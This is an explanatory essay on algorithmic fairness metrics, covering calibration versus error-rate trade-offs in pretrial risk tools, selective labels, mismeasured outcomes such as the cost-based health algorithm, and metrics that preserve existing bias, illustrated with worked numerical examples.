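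Suppose a court has perfectly accurate risk estimates for two groups of 1,000 defendants each, and everyone's risk of a new arrest is either 60% or 20%. The court detains those at 60% and releases those at 20%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants at 60% risk, all detained | 500 | 250 |
| Defendants at 20% risk, all released | 500 | 750 |
| Base rate | 400 / 1,000 = 40% | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |
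| Positive predictive value | 300 / 500 = 60% | 150 / 250 = 60% |
| True positive rate | 300 / 400 = 75% | 150 / 300 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 200 / 600 = 33% | 100 / 700 = 14% |

Group 1's false positive rate is more than twice group 2's, even though the court makes the same decision for any two people with the same risk. The court could raise group 2's rate to 33% by detaining about 167 of its members with a 20% risk, while releasing everyone in group 1 with that risk. Or it could lower group 1's rate to 14% by releasing about 286 people with a 60% risk, of whom about 171 would be arrested again. Neither option is obviously fairer than the original policy.

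Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, make this objection to equal error rates in general. They argue that equalizing the rates often means treating low-risk people in one group as high-risk, or high-risk people in another as low-risk, which may harm both groups. They usually prefer to estimate risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. This can mean taking sex into account, because women tend to reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk.

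Infra-marginality is a problem for predictive values too. Outcome tests for discrimination compare how often decisions succeed in each group. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender may have held them to a higher standard. But repayment rates can also differ under a single standard, as the predictive values do in Hedden's two rooms. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) developed a test that estimates thresholds and risk distributions together. When they applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, they found that the ordinary outcome test could give misleading results.

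The objection is strongest when the scores are good estimates of each person's risk. A defendant may get a middling score only because the court knows little about them, whereas a coin labelled 0.5 really is unpredictable. Corbett-Davies and Goel show how a bank could deliberately exclude Black applicants by scoring people only by neighbourhood and ignoring their income and credit history. The bank would then refuse loans to creditworthy people in poorer areas, but its scores would still be calibrated by race if Black and white applicants in each neighbourhood defaulted at similar rates. An error-rate gap can be a useful warning here, because it may result from the bank's choice of data.

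### Belief and action

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) argues that predictive value and error rates are relevant to different questions. Predictive value helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant, but fairness is mostly about how the judge treats the defendant, and for that the judge must also consider how harmful mistakes would be.

In one of her examples, a family finds a bat in their house. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that their baby has rabies but recommends treatment anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. With that same belief, the juror should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, where a wrongful finding against him is less serious.

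If equal predictive value is mainly about belief, then a conflict between predictive value and error rates is not a conflict between two kinds of fair treatment. Hellman proposes a different measure of treatment, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate (the share of people with the outcome whom the tool misses). Suppose jurors convicted white defendants only when guilt was beyond reasonable doubt, but convicted Black defendants when guilt was merely more likely than not. This would be unequal treatment, and it would lead to more wrongful convictions for each wrongful acquittal among Black defendants than among white defendants. In the COMPAS data, the ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, which makes it look as if the tool applied a harsher standard to Black defendants.

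Hellman concedes that this appearance can mislead, because the ratio reflects everyone the tool scored, not just people against whom the evidence is equally strong. In the invented court above, the ratio is 1.3 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2, although both groups face the same threshold. She therefore treats unequal ratios as grounds for suspecting unfairness, not as unfair in themselves. They give the court a reason to spend more on checking its data and to ask whether the tool is perpetuating an earlier injustice.

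So Hellman and Hedden disagree less than their starting points suggest. Neither thinks unequal error rates are always unfair, and Hedden accepts that they may be evidence of unfairness. They disagree more about calibration, which Hedden considers a plausible requirement and Hellman considers mainly a matter of information.

There are good reasons to doubt that fairness requires calibration within groups. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them but not others. Suppose 30% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants with a score of 0.3 are arrested again. If half of the Black defendants with that score are women, with a 10% rate, and half are men, with a 50% rate, the score greatly overstates the women's risk. Calibrating by race and sex would fix this but leave similar problems for age, neighbourhood and so on. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated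 for every possible group.

Fleisher also describes fair systems that are not calibrated. For example, a city might give every house the maximum score for lead paint risk so that it treats them all. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so the same score corresponds to different rates of lead paint for Black and white owners, but nobody has a reasonable complaint. One could reply that giving every house the maximum score is a decision to treat them all, not an estimate of risk. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* also rejects calibration as a necessary condition for fairness, and allows in principle for adjusting a tool's results to counteract unequal false positive rates.

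### Fair predictions and fair allocations

The reply about lead paint depends on separating a prediction from the decision that follows. Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, argues that the search for one formal criterion conflates these two stages. A prediction is meant to be accurate, while a decision allocates something good or bad, so a system can be fair at one stage and unfair at the other. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, go further, arguing that fairness concerns only the consequences of decisions.

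An example by Castro, which Fleisher recounts, shows why the decision matters. A tool lists defendants at high risk of committing a violent offence while on bail, and it wrongly lists more men than women. If the court jails everyone on the list, the wrongly listed men have a serious complaint. If the court instead offers everyone on the list free anger management counselling, the false positive rates are the same, but it is hard to see what complaint these men would have.

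Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, offer a way to work out which metric fits a decision. They ask what benefit or harm (U) the decision distributes, and what, if anything, justifies giving people unequal shares of it. They call the second item the justifier (J). They build on Fair Equality of Chances, a principle that other researchers had introduced and that they extend to more metrics. It requires people with the same justifier to have the same expected benefit whatever their group, so that E(U | J = j, A = a) is the same for every group a. Different choices of U and J lead to different metrics:

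| Metric | What the decision distributes (U) | What justifies unequal shares (J) |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | The decision itself | The person's outcome |
| Sufficiency | The outcome | The decision the person received |
| Demographic parity | The decision itself | Nothing |

In pretrial decisions, separation fits the view that a court distributes liberty and that only a defendant's future conduct justifies unequal shares of it. Demographic parity fits the view that no difference between the groups' members justifies unequal shares. Sufficiency is harder to defend here, because a new arrest is not a benefit that a court distributes among defendants. Sufficiency makes more sense for a medical treatment, where the outcome is a cure and everyone treated has an equal claim to benefit.

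On this approach, many conflicts between metrics are disagreements about what a decision distributes and who has a claim to it. Once a court settles those questions, it may find that only one of the metrics matters for its decision. But it can't use the principle to settle them. Someone who thinks that disadvantage shapes defendants' conduct may deny that conduct justifies unequal detention, and counting errors won't resolve that dispute.

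According to Fleisher, Beigang tried in 2023 to make the criteria themselves compatible by modifying separation and sufficiency. He used a procedure called matching, which generally means comparing people who are alike in relevant respects. In the invented court, we could compare 250 people at 60% risk and 500 people at 20% risk from each group. The false positive rate would then be 20% in both groups, and the positive predictive value 60%. But this comparison leaves out 250 of the high-risk people in group 1, so it hides the heavier burden of detention on that group. Someone also has to decide which respects are relevant. Fleisher adds that matching relies on idealized assumptions that real cases often don't meet.

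Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, instead weaken calibration to a criterion they call Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, but unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with separation outside trivial cases. The mathematical conflict therefore depends on the exact form of the criteria. Whether using Spanning also removes the moral conflict depends on whether it preserves what made calibration desirable.

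### What people consider fair

People's own judgements also depend on why a disparity exists, according to a survey by Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*. They asked participants about a hypothetical system for detecting cancer in patients of two races. Participants usually saw how accurate a model was when trained on each race separately, and sometimes how much data there was for each. They then rated the fairness of three combined systems. If the separate models were 88% and 78% accurate, for example, the combined systems would be:

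- 88% accurate for both races
- 83% accurate for both races
- 88% accurate for one race and 78% for the other.

Participants preferred systems that were equally accurate for both races when the separate models were equally accurate, or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed in accuracy by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. This preference was weaker when the race with the more accurate model also had 3 or 20 times as much data, and the differences between the ratings were not statistically significant. Participants seem to have been less willing to accept a gap when unequal data collection might explain it.

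Many participants rated the unequal system above one that was 88% accurate for everyone. This is surprising, since the equal system would help one race without harming the other. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the original accuracies as a reference point. Some may also have doubted that the equal system was possible.

The survey is limited evidence about public opinion. Of the 380 people who started it, 85 completed it and passed the quality checks, and most were young, well educated and familiar with machine learning. Another limitation is that its questions were about overall accuracy, and people might feel differently about unequal false positive rates when a false positive means jail.

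### From a gap to an intervention

According to Hedden, a gap in error rates can be a sign of a problem, such as a tool's reliance on a proxy for race, without being wrong in itself. The strength of this evidence depends on each group's base rate and its mix of clear and unclear cases. This fits the modest part of Mitchell and colleagues' claim, that a metric can signal a need for investigation. But if calibration is the only statistical criterion that fairness requires, the impossibility results do not reveal a dilemma, and the reason to intervene has to come from what an investigation of the gap finds, not from the trade-off alone.

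Hedden supports interventions outside the algorithm. He compares the problem to a congestion charge, which reduces traffic but costs poorer drivers a larger share of their income. He thinks it would be better for a city to keep the charge simple and cut taxes for low earners than to complicate it with exemptions. Similarly, a government could keep an accurate risk score and address injustice through criminal justice reform or the tax system. He accepts that such reforms may be politically impossible, in which case there may be good reason to modify or abandon even a fair algorithm.

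Fleisher treats all the metrics, including calibration, as evidence of fairness or unfairness that further information can outweigh. For COMPAS, he gives the unequal false positive rates more weight than calibration because they concern who suffers unnecessary detention. But he warns against responding to a gap by changing only the evidence, which he calls "news management". For example, Broward County could have equalized the false positive rates by raising white defendants' scores. That would have improved the metric and put more white defendants at risk of needless detention, without making any Black defendant better off.

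The case for intervention is stronger if one believes a court owes people both separation and sufficiency. On that view, using any imperfect tool wrongs someone as long as base rates differ, and the only realistic way to avoid this is to change the base rates. But under Fair Equality of Chances, this view is hard to defend for pretrial detention, because its defenders would have to treat both liberty and new arrests as things the court distributes among defendants.

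## What do the metrics miss when the data are incomplete or mismeasured?

Most fairness metrics require a complete table of decisions and outcomes. The court in the invented trial run had one because it released all 1,000 defendants, but real courts see outcomes only for the people they release. This is called the selective labels problem. The outcomes they see can also be wrong. An audit can therefore find equal error rates when the true rates differ widely.

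### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a court checks a risk tool on its old cases, which judges decided without the tool. Group A has 600 defendants who would not be rearrested if released, and group B has 800. The judges released half of the 600 and seven-eighths of the 800.

| Defendants who would have no new arrest | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 300, of whom the tool flags 60 | 700, of whom the tool flags 140 |
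| Detained | 300, of whom the tool flags 180 | 100, of whom the tool flags 60 |
| False positive rate among the released | 60 / 300 = 20% | 140 / 700 = 20% |
| False positive rate among all | 240 / 600 = 40% | 200 / 800 = 25% |

An auditor who has outcomes only for released defendants will find a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, but the true rates are 40% for group A and 25% for the other group. In the table, the tool flags 20% of the released and 60% of the detained in both groups. The true rates differ because judges needlessly detained far more people in group A. Judges and tools tend to react to the same things, such as a long criminal record, so the people missing from the audit are the ones the tool is most likely to flag by mistake.

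Medical researchers call a version of this problem verification bias. Doctors order a definitive test mainly for patients they suspect of having a disease, so accuracy measured only on tested patients can be wrong for everyone else. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes and connects it to machine learning, where developers often evaluate a model only on patients who had the test.

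Some missing outcomes exist but go unobserved, while others never occur. A patient has a disease or doesn't, whether or not anyone tests for it, but an applicant whom the bank refused has no loan to repay. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for both cases. It also points out that demographic parity avoids the problem because it uses decisions, not outcomes.

### Fair in the data, unfair in use

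Developers also use incomplete records to correct their tools, for example by setting a separate threshold for each group so that error rates match. Kallus and Zhou (2018) proved in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that a tool adjusted this way can remain unfair in the full population. Under certain conditions, the remaining unfairness falls on the same group that the earlier decisions disadvantaged.

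Suppose a bank has lent to applicants from group A with middling credit scores but demanded high scores from group B. Its loan records then leave out the creditworthy people in group B whom it turned away for having lower scores. If a developer uses these records to choose thresholds that would approve 80% of creditworthy borrowers in each group, the threshold for group B will be too high. When the bank applies the thresholds to all its applicants, it will approve well under 80% of the creditworthy people in group B, but closer to 80% of those in group A.

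Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt". Their strongest theorem assumes that past screening made creditworthy members of one group look worse in the data than in the population, and those of the other group look better. They concede that this is unlikely if the lender acted rationally, because it would have picked higher scorers from both groups. For most purposes, it is enough that screening distorted one group's scores more than the other's throughout the range in which the thresholds fall. In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, this condition held over a wide range. Any tool adjusted to approve the same share of creditworthy borrowers in each group, for shares from 58% to 95%, would have disadvantaged the underprivileged group among all applicants.

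They also tested the idea on stop-and-frisk, a New York City policy under which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model on the records of these stops to predict who was carrying a weapon, then adjusted it so that it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group among those stopped. To estimate what would happen if the police used the model on the whole city, they reweighted the stops to match the racial make-up of each precinct's residents. The model would then wrongly target:

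- 11% of innocent white people
- 14% of innocent Black people
- 15% of innocent Black Hispanic people
- 20% of innocent white Hispanic people.

These estimates rely on a strong assumption. Police keep no records of people they don't stop, so Kallus and Zhou assumed that, within each precinct and racial group, the people stopped were otherwise like the residents as a whole, including in the reasons for suspicion that officers recorded. That can't be quite right, since officers presumably stop people who look more suspicious than their neighbours. The percentages illustrate how an adjustment can fail, but they are weak evidence of how badly this one would have failed in New York.

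### Ways to fill the gap

The simplest remedy is to trust past decisions and assume that everyone the judges detained would have had a new arrest. This does not correct the audit in the invented example. The false positive rate covers only people without a new arrest, so it still excludes the 300 detained people in group A and the 100 in group B, and stays at 20% for both groups. Samad and colleagues made a similar assumption in their mortgage comparison, where they treated every rejected applicant as a future defaulter. Mitchell and colleagues discuss a narrower version, in which judges are trusted only about types of defendant they never released, and consider even that convenient but unlikely to hold.

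A court can instead extrapolate: it can fit a model to released defendants and use it to predict what the detained ones would have done. This assumes that released and detained people with the same file would behave alike, or in statistical terms, that outcomes are "missing at random". But judges also see things in the courtroom that aren't recorded in the file. If they detain the people who worry them most, the detained will be riskier than released people with the same files. Extrapolation also requires comparable people among the released. If judges detained everyone with a certain kind of record, there are no outcomes for such people in the training data, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that machine learning models can perform poorly on people unlike those they were trained on.

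Kallus and Zhou recommend reweighting, which gives more weight to released defendants who resemble the detained ones. This method also assumes that outcomes are missing at random. It is easier for a bank, which has the files of the applicants it refused, than for the police.

#### Using differences between judges

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) avoid the assumption about files by using New York City's bail judge assignments. Within a given court and period, these assignments are close to random, so different judges see similar defendants, but some judges release far more of them than others.

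If a "supremely lenient" judge released nearly everyone, her records would show nearly everyone's outcomes, and because her defendants are a random sample, those outcomes would hold for the whole population. No such judge exists, but researchers can extrapolate from real judges. Suppose 20% of released defendants are arrested again under judges who release 60% of people, 24% under judges who release 80%, and 26% under judges who release 90%. The trend suggests a rate of about 28% if judges released everybody. Arnold and colleagues made this kind of estimate separately for Black and white defendants. They used the same method to estimate the share of each group who would be released on the algorithm's advice and then miss a court date or be arrested again. Together with the algorithm's recommendations, these estimates give its error rates for all defendants, including the detained.

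They applied the method to 595,186 cases before 268 judges, using an algorithm they had trained on released defendants. When set to release 73% of defendants, the city's actual rate, the algorithm recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Most of this gap was among defendants who would commit misconduct if released. Their estimates imply that the algorithm would recommend detaining about 51% of the Black defendants in this group and 35% of the white defendants. The gap among defendants who would not commit misconduct was too small to distinguish from zero.

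When Arnold and colleagues repeated the calculation using only released defendants, as an ordinary audit would, the estimate fell by 1.2 points, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Selective labels therefore hid about 15% of the disparity in New York, compared with all of it in the invented example. One probable reason is that New York's judges released nearly three-quarters of defendants, so relatively few outcomes were missing. Selective labels are probably a bigger problem where judges detain more people, or where their detention rates differ more between groups.

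The method assumes that judges are assigned effectively at random, that some judges have high release rates, and that the trend among them continues up to a release rate of 100%. It doesn't require a theory of how judges decide. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), by the same authors, uses it to study the judges' own choices. They suggest that it could also work for employers, doctors and benefits officers. It will not work where one official, or one piece of software, makes every decision by the same rule.

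The approach can also improve a tool. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024; final version in *American Economic Review: Insights*, June 2025), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found that a conventional algorithm scored Black defendants 2.5 points higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Nearly all its inputs contributed to the gap. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a previous felony conviction than white defendants who posed the same risk. The researchers estimated each of these differences, subtracted it from the input, and refitted the model with the correction for missing outcomes. The gap disappeared and the mean squared error fell by 12.1%. They call this a rare "free lunch", but note that the adjustment uses race explicitly and so might break American discrimination law.

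#### Collecting outcomes, or admitting a range

A court could also collect the missing outcomes by releasing some people it would normally detain. In *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2020) say that learning theory recommends this kind of exploration, but they ask whether one part of the population would bear more of the burden. Releasing a few risky defendants may harm their neighbours, whereas a bank that makes a few risky loans loses some of its own money.

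Without experiments or further assumptions, an auditor can calculate a range of possible values. Suppose the judges in the invented example detained 500 people in group A, of whom the tool flags 300, and 200 in group B, of whom it flags 120. The auditor doesn't know which detainees would have been arrested again if released. At one extreme, all the flagged detainees would have been arrested and none of the others. At the other extreme, only the unflagged detainees would have been arrested, and all of them would have been.

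| False positive rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 60 / 500 = 12% | 140 / 780 = 18% |
| Highest possible | 360 / 600 = 60% | 260 / 820 = 32% |

The ranges overlap, so we can't even tell from the records which group has the higher false positive rate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops this approach for regulators and auditors who want to know whether a tool makes the best available trade-off between fairness and accuracy. It considers every pattern of missing outcomes consistent with the data. Assumptions about how judges choose whom to release can narrow the range. An auditor who reports a single number has made such assumptions, even if the report doesn't mention them.

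### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Pretrial tools are supposed to help courts prevent crime, but as Chouldechova and Roth point out, courts have data on who is arrested, not on who commits crimes. This would be true even if courts released every defendant before trial. When arrests mismeasure crime more for some groups than for others, Mitchell and colleagues call the problem *differential measurement error*.

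Suppose two groups have 1,000 defendants each, and 300 in each group would commit a crime if released. The police would catch 60% of the offenders in group A but only 30% in group B, and would arrest no innocent people. The court's records would show 180 new arrests in group A and 90 in group B. A tool that predicts arrest accurately would give group A scores twice as high on average, and an auditor who checked it against those records would find it perfectly calibrated, even though the groups offend at the same rate.

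Error rates would be misleading too. Of the 820 people in group A without a new arrest, 120 would have committed a crime, as would 210 of the 910 in group B. If the tool flagged these people, the audit would count them as false positives even though the prediction was correct. An auditor who knew the 60% and 30% detection rates could correct the figures, but no court has a list of undetected crimes from which to calculate those rates. According to Chouldechova and Roth, correcting biased data generally requires knowing how the measurement went wrong or judging what unbiased data would look like.

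Mitchell and colleagues note that some measures of credit history count only loans from formal institutions. Immigrant communities have historically relied more on informal lending, so people who reliably repaid relatives or neighbours may appear to have little history of repayment.

#### Diagnoses and blood tests

In medicine, researchers can sometimes check the record against a direct measurement. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compares blood tests with medical records for 186,449 people in UK Biobank, a research project that took blood from every participant at enrolment, whether or not a doctor had asked for a test. Among participants whose blood was in the range for diabetes, 19% had no diagnosis or treatment on record. The figures were 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia.

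The researchers then trained two sets of models to choose which undiagnosed people to test. One set learned from recorded diagnoses and the other from the blood results. When each model could pick 10% of people, those trained on diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer cases than those trained on blood results, depending on the disease. For diabetes, the two models did equally well for white participants, but the model trained on diagnoses found 32% of undiagnosed cases among non-white participants, compared with 89% for the model trained on blood results.

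The better model achieved this by selecting 74% of undiagnosed non-white participants for a test, and only about 3% of those selected had blood readings in the diabetes range. Testing so many people for so few positive results may be reasonable with a cheap blood test, but it would not be with something riskier. The blood measure is also imperfect because Black and South Asian people may have higher readings at the same blood sugar level, and a single reading is not a diagnosis.

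Records sometimes miss less illness in disadvantaged groups than in others. Anaemia was more likely to be on record for non-white participants (57%) than for white ones (36%), and for people in the most deprived areas than for those in the least deprived. Jeong and colleagues could not explain the difference, which remained after they accounted for severity. They also found that waiting for later diagnoses can be an unreliable way to evaluate a model. The model that best predicted who would later be diagnosed with anaemia was the worst at identifying who had blood results in the anaemia range at enrolment.

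### Predicting cost in place of need

The best-known audit of a mismeasured outcome is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). It examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for programmes offering help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The audit covered the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration.

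The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much a patient's care would cost the following year. Its cost predictions were well calibrated. At the median score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

Unlike most auditors, the researchers could link the scores to diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. At the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The algorithm had predicted costs correctly, but costs were a poor measure of need. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers suggest other causes,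 such as poverty, difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination and justified distrust of doctors.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kinds of data, changing only the outcome each predicted. The table describes the patients each model ranked in the top 3%.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
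|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The change made the model worse at finding patients with high costs and better at finding sick ones, so whether accuracy improved depends on the programme's purpose.

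People often quote a more dramatic result from the same study, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the Black share of patients above the cut-off, but this result comes from a simulation. The researchers repeatedly replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The rise measures how far the original ranking was from treating patients with equal needs equally, not what a retrained model achieved.

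Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% who would have been Black if the hospital had enrolled people at random within each band of scores. Enrolling the same number of patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own national data of 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on existing data, and the study does not report whether patients became healthier as a result.

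#### What later reviews say

Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, reviewed seven disputed medical algorithms. They are sceptical of equalising decision rates or error rates, which they think can harm patients in every group, but they accept the criticism of the cost-based algorithm. They think that case suggests developers can fix or prevent this kind of bias, "at least in some circumstances", by choosing targets carefully. They advise developers to ask how unequal access to care might distort a label. For example, they prefer a diabetes label that includes blood tests to one based only on whether a doctor has ever diagnosed the patient.

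The 2026 accounts mostly agree on the mechanism. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* treats biased labels as a form of measurement bias, in which a proxy may reflect access to care rather than illness. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* calls the 2019 study a classic case of both selection bias and proxy bias. Proxy bias is the better description, because the hospital had cost data for all the patients in the study and the error was in using those costs as a proxy for illness. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the findings came from one algorithm at one medical centre. That is true of the main analysis, but the manufacturer replicated the findings, so the problem is unlikely to have been limited to one hospital.

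*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested AEquity, a tool meant to make such problems easier to detect, on the same choice between predicting total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. The paper reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased target. A hospital could check a sample that small, but the tool can only compare outcomes already recorded.

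The 2019 audit is good evidence that a fairness metric can lead an organisation to change something important. The researchers found the problem only because they checked calibration for health as well as for cost. The remedy was a better prediction target, which could direct more help to Black patients within the programme but left in place the barriers that had made their care cheaper than that of equally sick white patients.

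## Can accurate data still carry injustice into a decision?

Suppose a court had a perfect record of every crime, including those the police never discover. Mitchell and colleagues say this data would be statistically unbiased because it would match the world. They would still consider it morally biased, since crime rates also depend on objectionable social arrangements, including how the law defines crime. If a legislature bans a drug popular in one neighbourhood and permits one popular in another, perfect records will show more crime in the first neighbourhood. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this societal bias may have no technical solution.

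Some institutions already ignore accurate information for moral reasons. American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type, and one pretrial tool stopped counting missed court dates after a set period. These facts are still true and may help predict behaviour, but someone has decided how long they should count against a person.

### A risk assessment that makes no mistakes

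Green asks what would happen if a pretrial tool predicted perfectly. He argues that Black people in the United States are at higher risk of committing crimes, even after accounting for unequal policing. He attributes the higher risk to past and present discrimination, not to any inherent tendency.

The two invented groups of 1,000 defendants still have base rates of 50% and 30%, but the outcome is now an actual crime, perfectly recorded. The court detains everyone the tool flags. The table compares the original tool with a perfect one.

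| | Original tool, 50% group | Original tool, 30% group | Perfect tool, 50% group | Perfect tool, 30% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People detained | 500 | 300 | 500 | 300 |
| Detained needlessly | 200 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect tool satisfies both separation and sufficiency, so it would have ended the COMPAS dispute. Yet the court detains as many people from each group as before. If past injustice explains the whole difference in base rates, 200 of the people jailed from the 50% group would not have committed a crime in a fairer society. Green concludes that such a tool would appear fair while in effect punishing Black communities for conditions unjustly imposed on them. Detention also makes a conviction more likely and harms people's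 later job prospects.

In the tool's defence, it spares 320 people a needless detention, and Green accepts that it could help low-risk Black defendants whom a judge might otherwise stereotype. Releasing the extra 200 people would mean more victims of crime, some of them probably in the same neighbourhoods. These are strong reasons to prefer the perfect tool to the original one, but they don't explain why members of one group should bear more of the burden of an injustice they suffered. Green also objects to jailing people for crimes they have not yet committed, and that objection would apply even if the base rates were equal. His proposed reforms therefore address both the disparities and the harm of detention.

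The example also shows a limit to what trade-offs can reveal. When prediction is perfect, separation and sufficiency no longer conflict, so a court that looked beyond its predictions only when the two conflicted would see no reason to act.

### Metrics that a perfect predictor always satisfies

If the decision D always equals the outcome Y, the true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is 0% in every group, whatever the base rates. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, call a fairness metric *bias preserving* if a perfect predictor of the recorded outcome always satisfies it. Of the 20 metrics in a 2018 review, they classify 13 as bias preserving, including separation, equal opportunity, equal accuracy and calibration. Two of the 13 qualify only if perfect prediction is possible without explicitly using an attribute such as race or sex.

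Wachter and colleagues object that these metrics treat the recorded outcome as something a model should reproduce. For example, an employer might train a model on records of which recruits passed probation. If a hostile workplace drove women out, the records of who left would still be accurate, and a model that predicted them perfectly would pass all the error-rate tests.

They also discuss the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used in 2020, when the pandemic prevented students from sitting their A-levels. The algorithm adjusted predicted grades to match each school's past results, which held down the grades of strong students at weaker schools. After a public outcry, officials raised grades to match teachers' predictions. This corrected a technical error but did not address the unequal access to good schools and tutoring behind the past results. Even a perfect forecast of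 every student's exam grade would have reflected that inequality.

The term "bias preserving" describes a logical property of a metric and does not imply that the metric is unfair. A scan that detected every tumour would also satisfy bias-preserving metrics, and it would find more cancer in older patients than in younger ones without wronging anyone. Wachter and colleagues say people should decide whether the biases in the recorded outcomes are acceptable before using one of these metrics. They add that other metrics are not automatically suitable either.

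Demographic parity, one of those remaining metrics, detects the 20-point gap in detention rates that the perfect tool leaves. But it would detect a similar gap in the results of the perfect cancer scan, so it cannot show whether a gap is unjust. It also doesn't specify how to close a gap. The court could equalise detention rates by releasing 200 future offenders from the 50% group or detaining 200 people from the other group who would commit no crime.

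Enforcing parity in lending can harm the people it is supposed to help. Wachter and colleagues warn that a lender might approve people who can't repay because social bias has kept their pay low. More of them could then go bankrupt, which would deepen the inequality.

Conditional demographic parity is a compromise that requires equal decision rates only among people who are alike in some chosen respect, such as salary. But if employers underpay women, comparing women only with men on the same salary leaves out the effect of underpayment. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that developers may choose a condition because it makes their system look good, and recommend publishing the choice so that others can challenge it.

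Organisations face different legal incentives in the European Union and the United States. Wachter and colleagues argue that EU non-discrimination law aims to change unequal conditions as well as stop new discrimination. An organisation that relies on a bias-preserving metric despite a known disparity may therefore give claimants evidence against it and have to justify the disparity. Green notes that in the United States, explicitly setting a higher risk threshold for Black defendants would in many cases violate the law against disparate treatment.

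### Are the differences real?

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace disagreements about metrics to assumptions about the world. They distinguish the qualities a decision-maker cares about from the data that stand in for them. A college may want students with grit, for example, but have only their answers to a survey about grit. The college then has to make an assumption about how the two are related:

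- **What you see is what you get.** The data reflect real differences between people. Formally, the distance between any two people in the data is within a small ε of the true distance.
- **We're all equal.** The groups have nearly the same distribution of the underlying quality, whatever the data show. Formally, the distance between any two groups' true distributions is below a small ε.

If the data reflect real differences, the college should treat applicants with similar records similarly. No yes-or-no decision can do this for everyone, because two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) adds that calibration also fits the assumption that the differences are real, since it allows different decisions for groups with different base rates. If the groups are in fact equal, a gap in admission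 rates must come from the data or from the college's procedure, and demographic parity is the natural metric.

Each metric can do harm if its assumption is false. Friedler and colleagues show that equalising decisions between groups that really differ discriminates against the group that performs better. If the groups are equal but the records are distorted, a college that trusts the records reproduces the distortion in its admissions.

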